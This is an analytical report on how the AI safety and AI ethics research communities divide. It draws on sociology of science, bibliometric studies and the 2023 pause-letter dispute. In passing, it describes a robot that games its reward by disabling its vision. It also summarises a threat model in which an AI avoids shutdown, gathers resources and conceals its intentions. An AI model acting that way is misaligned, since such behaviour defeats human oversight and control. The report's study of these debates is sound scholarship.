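# How communities concerned with technological risk divide and reunite, and what this suggests for AI safety and AI ethics

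## AI safety, AI ethics and the study of divisions among experts

AI safety and AI ethics are research communities that study the dangers of artificial intelligence. AI safety aims to keep advanced AI systems controllable and to prevent them from causing catastrophic harm. This includes existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and transparency, and on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Both communities warn about the same companies and often the same products, but they have developed largely separately. In 2023 their differences led to a public quarrel over an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

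Splits of this kind are older than AI. Sociologists have studied them among anatomists, physicists and peace campaigners, and most of the useful terms for describing them come from that work.

### The two communities

AI safety began as speculation about machines more capable than people. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and that everything would then depend on keeping such machines under control. Organised work came much later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a wide readership. Two years later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers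 from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, recast part of that worry as ordinary machine learning problems. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, and so might learn to disable its vision.

AI safety researchers now publish at the large machine learning conferences and their workshops, in technical reports from AI companies and non-profit laboratories, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion. A typical question is how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot check themselves.

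AI ethics grew out of law, social science and computing. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum catalogued kinds of bias in computer systems in 1996, and the field expanded as lenders, employers and courts came to rely on software that makes predictions about individuals. Computer scientists started a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in 2014. A full conference, now known as FAccT, followed in 2018, and a second one, on AI, ethics and society, opened the same year. At the first FAccT meeting, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Researchers in the field typically ask whether a hiring or lending system treats one group worse than another, and who should decide what counts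 as worse.

*Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) sorts this research into three kinds. The first sets out ethical principles. The second is technical, and includes measures of bias, methods for reducing it, and "factsheets" that record what a model is for and how well it performs. The third draws on feminist and decolonial thought and calls for social justice. Studies of fairness also divide by the type of harm they address. Some concern who gets what, as when someone is refused a loan or held before trial. Others concern how software represents people, as when a program ties occupations to one gender or handles the dialect of a marginalised group poorly. Much of the work on representation still goes into defining the problem.

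The field also draws a somewhat different set of people from the rest of machine learning. Tao and Varshney used authors' names to estimate their gender and ethnicity across machine learning papers on a large preprint server. Among authors they classed as white, the average estimated probability of being male was 0.82 for those who had posted nothing under "computers and society" and 0.74 for those who had posted only there. The gap was wider among authors they classed as black or Hispanic and narrower among those they classed as Asian. As they acknowledge, names are a poor guide to gender and ethnicity, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

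The labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are both loose. "Responsible AI", "trustworthy machine learning" and "ethical AI" all cover roughly the same ground as AI ethics, while companies use "safety" for anything from preventing a loss of human control to stopping a chatbot from swearing. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, is hard to place under either label. AI safety researchers value it as a way to find hidden faults in a model, and AI ethics researchers want it so that people can contest decisions. Yet many interpretability researchers, according to Tao and Varshney, do not think their methods have any societal side, and few of their papers appear at venues like FAccT. Many people who work on privacy, medical AI or competition law would not use either label for themselves.

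### Boundary-work

Philosophers long looked for a test that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by evidence, and others proposed different tests, but none won general acceptance. Journal editors, funders and universities still distinguish science from non-science every day. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) explained this with the concept of boundary-work, which he defined as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to build a social boundary that leaves some intellectual activities outside science. He expected disciplines and specialties within science to argue against each other in the same way, and the term now covers any effort by experts to separate their own legitimate knowledge from that of rivals or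 outsiders.

Gieryn distinguished three goals that lead people to draw such lines. They may want to expel rivals who claim the same title, which he called monopolization and later writers mostly call expulsion. They may want to expand into territory that another profession holds. Or they may want to protect their autonomy by blaming somebody outside the line for bad consequences.

His example of expulsion comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century. Phrenologists held that the brain is made up of separate organs, each serving one mental faculty, and that an organ's size shows the strength of its faculty, so a trained person could judge character by feeling the bumps on a skull. Their leading advocate in the city, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a man of science until at least 1820. The anatomists of the medical school and their allies wanted to expel him from science, and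 the two sides fought over three things.

Combe and his opponents disagreed about religion, method and who was qualified to judge phrenology. Combe said that phrenology could supply a foundation for true Christianity, and his opponents replied that a man with a religious mission could not weigh evidence dispassionately. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men, and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, which deals in approximate sizes felt by hand, so Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant. Hamilton also challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe told his audiences to examine nature for themselves because, he said, the experts had already made up their minds.

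The anatomists won. As a result, Combe failed to get the chair of logic at the university, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas but never accepted Combe as one of them.

Gieryn points out that the anatomists stood to lose their professional reputation, a settled division of labour within the university, and a peace with the Church that Combe was threatening. But Combe was wrong about skulls, and Hamilton rightly objected that no measurement could count against Combe's theory. An expert group can have both a selfish motive and a sound reason for drawing a boundary. Showing that AI ethics or AI safety researchers gain something by dismissing the other side therefore does not show that the dismissal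 is mistaken. Gieryn makes a related point when he declines to accuse any of his subjects of bad faith.

John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the Victorian public, wanted money and school places for science, and both the clergy and the engineers stood in his way. He described science as practical and grounded in observed fact when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake when arguing against the engineers. Both descriptions had some truth, and Tyndall chose whichever one distinguished science from the rival he was facing. Autonomy was the goal in 1982, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences responded to government plans to restrict scientific communication, which the government feared was helping the Soviet military. The panel separated basic university research from its technological uses and said the leaks came from the uses. In the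 same report, it reminded legislators that basic research drives technology and hinted that they should pay for more of it.

In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) extended the argument to further disputes, including those over cold fusion, organic farming and the standing of social science in the US Congress, and again found no stable criterion for distinguishing science from non-science. On this view, what counts as science depends on who is contesting it and what they need.

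Tao and Varshney applied the idea to machine learning. They predicted that mainstream researchers would either expel work on society from the field or expand the field to include knowledge from lived experience of discrimination. Their first test case was an exchange on Twitter in June 2020, after users found that a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned black, Hispanic and Asian faces into white-looking ones. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, attributed this to training photographs of mainly white people. Gebru, then at Google, answered that researchers could not explain such harms by biased datasets alone, and told him to listen to people from marginalised communities. Gebru had earlier co-written a paper that also expressed concern about biases in datasets, so the two were close on that technical point but disagreed about whose knowledge counts.

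In the second case, Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020, partly because she was reluctant to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. According to Tao and Varshney, the executives responsible objected that the paper brought in a decolonial perspective at the expense of technical methods for reducing bias. Tao and Varshney conclude that the two cases together show a little expansion and a lot of expulsion.

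Two episodes involving the same researcher are weak evidence for a prediction. Both also concern the division between AI ethics and mainstream machine learning. They don't establish that a similar division exists between AI ethics and AI safety, since many AI safety researchers were themselves on the margins of machine learning for years.

### Frames, boundary objects and boundary organisations

Boundary-work concerns standing, but groups that grant each other's standing can still disagree about what has gone wrong. Sociologists of protest describe such disagreements in terms of frames, which are accounts of what the problem is, who or what causes it and what to do about it. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, use "diagnostic framing" for identifying the problem and assigning blame, and "prognostic framing" for proposing a remedy. The American nuclear disarmament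 movement of the 1980s split over diagnosis. Its member groups all feared nuclear war, but they blamed it variously on moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States divided over remedy, with one wing campaigning for abolition and the other defending condemned prisoners case by case. The two wings kept in touch because each recognised that it needed the other. Diagnosis tends to narrow the choice of remedy, so disagreements about causes usually lead to disagreements about remedies. People who trace the danger of AI to systems that escape human control will look for technical safeguards and limits on training, while those who trace it to the unchecked power of AI companies will look to labour law, liability and antitrust.

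Groups can also work together without settling any of this. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer showed how in a 1989 study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which depended on professional biologists, amateur naturalists and trappers who had very different reasons for taking part. They cooperated through boundary objects, which are things that several groups can use while understanding them differently. The amateurs' maps of California, for example, marked trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps used the same outline of the state to show ecological zones. Specimens and field notes worked in a similar way, and the museum's director set standard methods for collecting them so that scientists could use what amateurs gathered. A dataset or a standard test of AI models might play this role for AI safety and AI ethics. Later critics of the concept caution that somebody always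 decides what form these objects take, and that the form usually suits some users better than others.

A boundary organisation is an institution that connects groups. David Guston introduced the term in 1999 for bodies that answer to both scientists and politicians, and his case was the office that handles patents and licences for the US National Institutes of Health. Politicians wanted proof that public research was yielding useful products, while scientists wanted help with inventions and no interference in the laboratory. By serving both, the office made routine a negotiation that might otherwise have caused repeated disputes. Guston was writing about science and politics, so applying his idea to two groups of experts who distrust each other stretches it somewhat.

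### Joint research and coalitions

"Cooperation" between AI safety and AI ethics can mean either joint research or a coalition. In joint research, people from both communities produce knowledge together, for example in a paper, a dataset or an audit of a model. In a coalition, separate organisations pool resources for a shared goal, such as passing a law, but keep their own identities.

Joint research and coalitions require different things of their participants. Co-authors have to agree on a method and on what would count as a result, and each vouches for the other's competence. Coalition partners need to agree only on what they are demanding, even if they think each other's reasons foolish. But their own supporters may ask why they are sharing a platform with people they criticised last month, whereas a technical paper with mixed authorship can pass almost unnoticed. An AI safety group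 and an AI ethics group might therefore back the same bill on independent audits but be unable to write an audit together, or they might be able to write the audit but not back the bill. Boundary objects are mostly relevant to joint research, and frame disputes mostly to coalitions.

### Which earlier cases can serve as evidence

Too little has happened between the AI safety and AI ethics communities to show how relations between such groups usually develop, so this report looks at older technologies. A case is useful if rival groups warned about the same technology and if scholars or participants documented it well enough for others to check the account. Climate change, environmental justice, nanotechnology, genetic engineering, dangerous virus research, nuclear weapons, laboratory siting and toxic chemicals all meet both conditions.

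Both conditions distort the picture. Requiring good documentation favours famous cases, and cases usually become famous through open conflict. Gieryn's 2008 chapter *Cultural Boundaries* compares two places that illustrate this. In 2005, lawyers at a courthouse in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, argued over whether intelligent design, the doctrine that life shows the work of a designer, belonged in school science lessons. Each side had to state what science is, and a full transcript survives. At the Clark Center, a Stanford laboratory building that opened in 2003, biologists, engineers, physicists and computer scientists work side by side at benches on wheels. Hardly anyone there has occasion to discuss where science ends and politics begins, so a historian would find very little to quote from Stanford compared with Harrisburg.

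Quiet cooperation between risk communities also leaves few records. Two groups that shared data peacefully for ten years may be mentioned together only in a paper's acknowledgements, and a coalition that collapsed at its second meeting probably never had a name. Selecting only cases with rival groups adds to the problem, because it excludes every technology whose critics got along from the start. The remaining cases are therefore likely to make division look more common and more bitter than it was, and they cannot show how often alliances succeed. They are better evidence of how groups divide and reunite. One well-documented alliance between groups that distrusted each other, however unusual, is enough to show that such alliances are possible.

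## How far apart the two research communities are

Two pairs of researchers have used published papers to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at whether papers from one field discuss the other. Both found a wide separation, although some of their figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

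### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, mostly on machine learning and language processing, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers about other subjects, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 609 of these papers (9.5%) were mixed, with terms from both lists. The rest divided almost evenly between safety papers, which used only safety terms, and ethics papers, which used only ethics terms.

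They then built a co-authorship network, in which a tie joins two people who have written a paper together. They dropped everyone with only one paper because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse, which left 4,564 authors. Their main measure was homophily, the share of ties that join members of the same group.

For example, a network might have three safety researchers (A, B and C) and three ethics researchers (D, E and F). A, B and C have all written papers with one another, D has written with E and with F, and C has written with D. Five of these six ties are within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. The safety researchers have four ties, three of them (75%) with each other. The ethics researchers have three ties, two of them (67%) with each other. Both figures are below 83% because the tie between C and D counts against each field separately but only once in the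 total.

The real network has almost the same proportions. Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is high, since only about half of all ties would fall within a group if two groups of similar size mixed at random.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers are tied if they share an author. Homophily there was lower, at 71.2%, and for safety papers alone it was 46.5%, so more than half of a typical safety paper's ties were to papers outside its field. They attribute the difference to a small number of bridge authors, who write a safety paper with one set of colleagues and an ethics paper with another.

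### How much depends on a few people

In the six-person example, every chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher passes through C and D. If C left, no tie between the fields would remain and homophily would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller tested the real network the same way, by removing the authors with the most ties. Homophily rose to 85.8% without the top 100 authors and to 90.7% without the top 400, so well-connected people seem to account for a disproportionate share of the links between the fields.

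Their other evidence for this is weaker. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors. Of these chains, 58.0% passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, and 88.1% passed through the best-connected 5%. But when they reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the shares were still 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the division between the fields. A few prolific authors connect people throughout this network, whichever field those people work in. Similarly, *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 papers by a group of social science PhD students, found that a small number of researchers with several affiliations hold the AI safety network together.

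Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as extremely fragile, because the share of chains carried by the top 1% of authors fell to zero once 100 authors had been removed. But removing 100 well-connected authors will naturally remove most or all of the 46 in the top 1%, and the share fell to zero with random labels too. Their figures don't support their claim that the real network falls apart faster than a randomised one. After 200 removals, the share carried by the top 5% had fallen from 88.1% to 50.8%, while with random labels it fell slightly more, from 86.4% to 47.5%.

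The evidence on distance within the network is also mixed. A chain of five or fewer ties connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But it connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five ties of a given safety author than of another given ethics author. AI ethics is itself loosely connected, which accounts for some of its distance from AI safety.

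### The authors who write on both

Roytburg and Miller classed 1,233 of the 4,564 authors in the network as purely safety, 1,003 as purely ethics and 2,328 (51%) as mixed. The share of mixed authors is surprising for two communities that are said to keep to themselves.

It also makes the 83.1% harder to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics, but this can't be right, because by their own definitions such people have published in only one of the two fields. A safety author and an ethics author could therefore never have written a paper together, and homophily would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted ties to mixed authors, but their overall figure and their two separate figures fit the arithmetic of a network with just two groups, as in the six-person example. They probably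 assigned each mixed author to the side with more of that person's work. If so, 83.1% of ties join people who lean the same way, and many of those people have also published on the other side.

The method also creates some of the homophily, because it labels people by the topics of their papers, and co-authors share a paper's topic. If a fairness specialist and an alignment specialist write about reward hacking together, the paper counts towards safety for both of them and makes them look more alike. Comparing the result with randomly shuffled labels doesn't solve this, because shuffling removes the built-in similarity along with any real preference for one's own side. A better test would label people by something other than their joint papers, such as their training or earlier work.

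The 51% figure is also uncertain. An author counts as mixed after one paper with a term from the other list, and the lists include common words such as "testing", "validation" and "transparency". In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, and it agreed with human readers on more than 90% of the 120 decisions they checked. But the keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety, ethics or mixed. The true share of authors who work on both could be well below half, though it would have to be very far below half before the two fields looked like separate populations.

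### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. For AI ethics, they took everything published since 2018 at FAccT and the conference on AI, ethics and society. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined an existing collection of safety papers with others from 35 organisations and individual researchers.

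A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The score for engagement measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions and priorities. The score for integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, and combined the two scores into four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of AI ethics papers | Share of AI safety papers |
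|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

In confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other field or reject its account of the problem outright. One paper in this group argues that fears of losing control of AI assume a competence that deployed systems often lack. In coexistence, researchers acknowledge the other field's concerns alongside their own but avoid the disagreements. In critical bridging, they state the disagreements openly and look for work that both sides could do despite them.

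Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers that the model could read in full. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a refusal to engage or a withdrawal from engagement, but the scores cannot show that anybody refused. A paper on the mathematics of exploration in robots, which has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics, is put in the same category as one whose authors deliberately avoided the subject. The study also makes no comparison with other neighbouring fields, such as labour economics and the sociology of work, where most papers presumably don't discuss the other field either. The figure does show that papers in each field very rarely discuss the other, and 75% of AI ethics papers and 60% of AI safety papers never even mention the other field.

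The two fields rarely engage with each other, and when they do, they behave differently. AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to be confrontational. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of AI ethics papers confront it, compared with 0.9% of AI safety papers. AI safety papers were about twice as likely to fall under coexistence and somewhat more likely to attempt bridging. The difference in bridging comes mostly from AI safety researchers mentioning AI ethics more often, since it nearly disappears among papers that mention the other field (4.8% for AI ethics and 5.4% for AI safety).

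The contrast in confrontation is weak evidence that AI safety researchers are more polite, because it rests on very few papers, 26 from AI ethics and 6 from AI safety. It may also reflect where each community publishes its criticism. The AI ethics conferences publish social criticism alongside technical work, so an attack on the assumptions of AI safety can appear there as a paper. AI safety researchers often argue in blog posts, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out because such posts rarely have usable publication data.

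### How reliable the sorting is

To check the language model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored all 172 papers that it had at first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement, which is usually described as moderate, and 0.38 for integration, usually described as fair.

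The human raters then reread the papers on which they and the model differed, looked at the model's reasons, and changed their scores where they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures do not measure independent agreement, since the raters had by then seen the model's reasons, so the first pair of figures is a better guide to how difficult these judgements are.

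The counts of 32, 72 and 59 are therefore uncertain. The check also covered only 100 of more than 3,300 disengaged papers, so it could have missed some misclassified ones. If the model misclassified just 2% of the disengaged papers, correcting the errors would add about 67 papers to the 163 now in the three rare modes. The main finding would hold even with much larger errors, because doubling the number of engaged papers would still leave about 91% disengaged.

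### Where the fields meet

The papers that do engage cluster around value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. About 31% each of bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, in which developers train a system to predict what people will prefer, appears in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational papers and 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging and confrontational papers differ on whether value alignment has a technical solution. Bridging papers typically take a technique from AI safety and discuss whose values it should serve, while confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for a machine.

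By contrast, robustness, meaning reliability when inputs are unusual or hostile, comes up in about 20% of disengaged papers but in none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational ones. Most other technical topics are also rare in papers that engage with the other field. Fairness may follow the same pattern. Papers that engage with the other field mention discrimination as a danger more often than disengaged papers do, but contribute methods for reducing it less often, although these differences are too small to rule out chance. Researchers from the two fields engage with each other's work on what AI should do and who should govern it, but seldom on engineering.

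Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields, though separate, both study opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak regulation and deliberate misuse, and they propose five joint research problems based on this overlap. The fields approach these subjects differently. For example, when a system meets data unlike its training data, AI safety researchers ask how much its performance drops, while AI ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. The titles and abstracts of papers in the two fields have grown more alike over the years, mainly because those from AI safety have moved closer to the average for AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have caused some of this by making all papers sound similar.

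### Neglect in print, quarrels elsewhere

Half the established authors write on both sets of topics, yet 95.4% of papers are disengaged. Both figures can be true because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told their model not to count shared topics as engagement. A researcher can publish on jailbreaking one year and on gender bias the next without discussing what the other community believes. The most likely reading of both studies is that people and topics cross between the fields more often than arguments do. In print, the two communities usually ignore each other. Fewer than 1% of papers are confrontational, and some of those contain careful criticism rather than abuse.

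Neither study covers the places where people argue most. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists social media, public wagers between researchers, the news media, conferences and preprints among the places where the dispute is most visible. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and company reports, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss fast-moving arguments on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. A low rate of confrontation in conference papers therefore doesn't rule out a great deal of it online.

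Advocacy groups are also missing from these numbers. Co-authorship and citation are signs of joint research, and an organisation that lobbies for a law may produce neither. Two such organisations could have worked together for years, or refused to, without affecting the numbers.

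## The case for opposition or separation

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom attack each other in published papers, but in March 2023 they quarrelled in public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, released an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in full in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), begins with worries about propaganda and job losses, which either community might have voiced, and goes on to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. Its demands included new regulators, audits, labels to distinguish synthetic media from real, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for technical safety research. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed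 it, as did Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that Gebru had been reluctant to withdraw before Google dismissed her. Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the dangers they considered more pressing: the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called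 ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing a paper for one sentence did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. The institute also said it recognised discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers as real harms of AI.

The two sides therefore shared several demands, but they disagreed about which danger to prioritize and who was to blame. Some people in each community concluded that they should oppose the other community or keep away from it.

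### Why some AI ethics researchers oppose the safety agenda

Roytburg and Miller call the main objection the distraction argument. The argument is that regulators, journalists and funders have limited attention, so every hearing on rogue machines takes time from harms that are already happening. On this view, the people suffering those harms have to wait until someone has dealt with a danger that may never come.

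Bender and Alex Hanna make the case at length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Bender is a linguist, and Hanna is research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Their examples of existing harm include wrongful arrests, wage theft through software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They call the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 toothless, and say the commitments hinted at an apocalypse instead of addressing real threats.

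The next argument is about responsibility. Gebru and her co-authors wrote in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Blaming a machine that has escaped control leaves out the company that sold it and the manager who bought it. Bender and Hanna (2026) made this complaint in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast about a panel on existential risk that US senator Bernie Sanders had hosted with Tegmark and others. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, pointed out that nobody discusses nuclear weapons as though the bombs made decisions. Hanna wanted the panel to ask which critical systems people were connecting to AI, because somebody decides to make each connection.

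The critics also argue that talk of extinction suits the companies, since warning that a product could destroy humanity advertises its power to investors. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of labour, as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that the companies lose nothing if advanced AI stays controllable, and that if it doesn't, their losses won't matter because everyone will be dead. A rule against discriminatory hiring software, by contrast, could cost them money next year.

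In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres used the history of ideas to explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most things that people can. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to technology that transforms or surpasses human beings. Rationalism here means an online movement for better reasoning. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future.

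Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to this bundle, which they trace in turn to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' attitudes to race, class and disability persist among the people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. In their view, AI safety is part of the harmful project. Torres made the same point in May 2026, telling Religion News Service (2026) that those who fear superintelligent AI and those who want to speed up its development are having a family dispute.

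The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a tool only if they know what it is for, and nobody can specify that for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru expanded on this in a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She said that older speech recognition software misheard words, but that Whisper, a multi-purpose OpenAI model that doctors use to transcribe notes about patients, has invented whole passages. In one case it turned a remark about a necklace into an account of a knife attack. Gebru therefore wants small tools for defined tasks.

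These critics reject coalitions as well as joint research. On the podcast, Maréchal said that progressives in Washington who want to ally with effective altruists wrongly assume that the enemy of their enemy is their friend. She added that effective altruist money for election campaigns and think tanks made this mistake easier to make. She conceded that the people on the panel, unlike those who want to speed AI up, had something resembling a moral compass.

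Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mostly on the safety side, replies directly to the distraction argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Häggström points out that one field's gain is the other's loss only if the total attention to AI's dangers is fixed. Warnings of catastrophe might instead persuade more people that AI needs watching, which could leave AI ethics with more attention than before. Researchers have since run experiments on which effect is larger.

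The steps about responsibility and profit are weaker. A company can benefit from a true warning, as the Edinburgh anatomists benefited from being right about phrenology. A warning about rogue AI also doesn't have to excuse anyone. The pause letter called for liability, and Sanders told his audience that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building a runaway train. Bender granted that the panel seemed to hold companies to account, but thought this was how it had won Sanders over.

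The history of the TESCREAL movements cannot show whether AI is dangerous, and it is a poor guide to what their members will support. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* asks whether the label tells us anything. The label covers both people racing to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for such a ban, and its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports the response. That demand is not far from what Gebru and Torres recommend. According to Häggström, Torres expects safety researchers who now ask for a slowdown to rejoin the race as soon as they think they can control the result. If Torres is right, a coalition for a temporary slowdown might still work, but one for a permanent ban would eventually break up.

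The case for opposition depends on the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. It also depends on the risk being negligible, because a real chance of extinction would hardly be a distraction. Bender says that superintelligence will never arrive. In their *Scientific American* article, she and Hanna compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, and denied that the models can reason. That comparison has become very hard to defend. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real programming problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026, according to figures that Hanna read out on the podcast. Hanna and Bender object that such tests measure real work badly and that the answers may have been in the training data. These are fair questions about one test, but leading companies now use AI to write almost all of their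 code, as the AI researcher David Krueger told the Sanders panel.

### Why some AI safety researchers put extinction first

In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who signed it, has put the odds of human extinction at 10% to 20% (Fortune, 2026). Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who also signed, said only that the odds are "not zero" and that anything more would be a guess.

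Häggström explains the reasoning behind such fears. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, so engineers can probably build something more capable, perhaps within years. Intelligence does not determine goals, so a very capable machine might pursue almost anything. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to succeed if nobody switched it off and it controlled more resources, and it might hide its intentions until it was strong enough to get its way. When Häggström wrote, nobody had a convincing plan for preventing this.

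The argument for giving extinction risk priority multiplies the size of the loss by the change in its probability. About eight billion people are alive today, so a research programme that cut the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives on average. Longtermists also count people who would be born later, and arrive at far larger numbers. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has become less keen on using it in public, because he thinks the danger that everyone alive could die within years is reason enough to act.

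Müller and Spielkamp agree that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to weighing them by multiplying their probability by the number of people affected. They point out that the probabilities are experts' opinions about something that has never happened, unlike frequencies from repeated coin tosses. Multiplying even a 1% chance by a nearly infinite number of future people makes every present concern look trivial, and the calculation leaves out the idea that some rights should not be traded away. They also describe a slower route to disaster, in which human rights violations erode democracy until governments can no longer coordinate against any threat. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as safety researchers rely on this calculation, because it will always override the other side's concerns.

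This objection most weakens the version that includes future generations. If only living people count, the benefit of preventing extinction is very large but finite, and a cheap measure against unsafe medical software could compete with it. However, the one-in-100,000 figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. The case for priority depends on extinction being a serious possibility. It also depends on further safety research making extinction noticeably less likely, because there would be no reason to spend more on a large risk that nobody can reduce.

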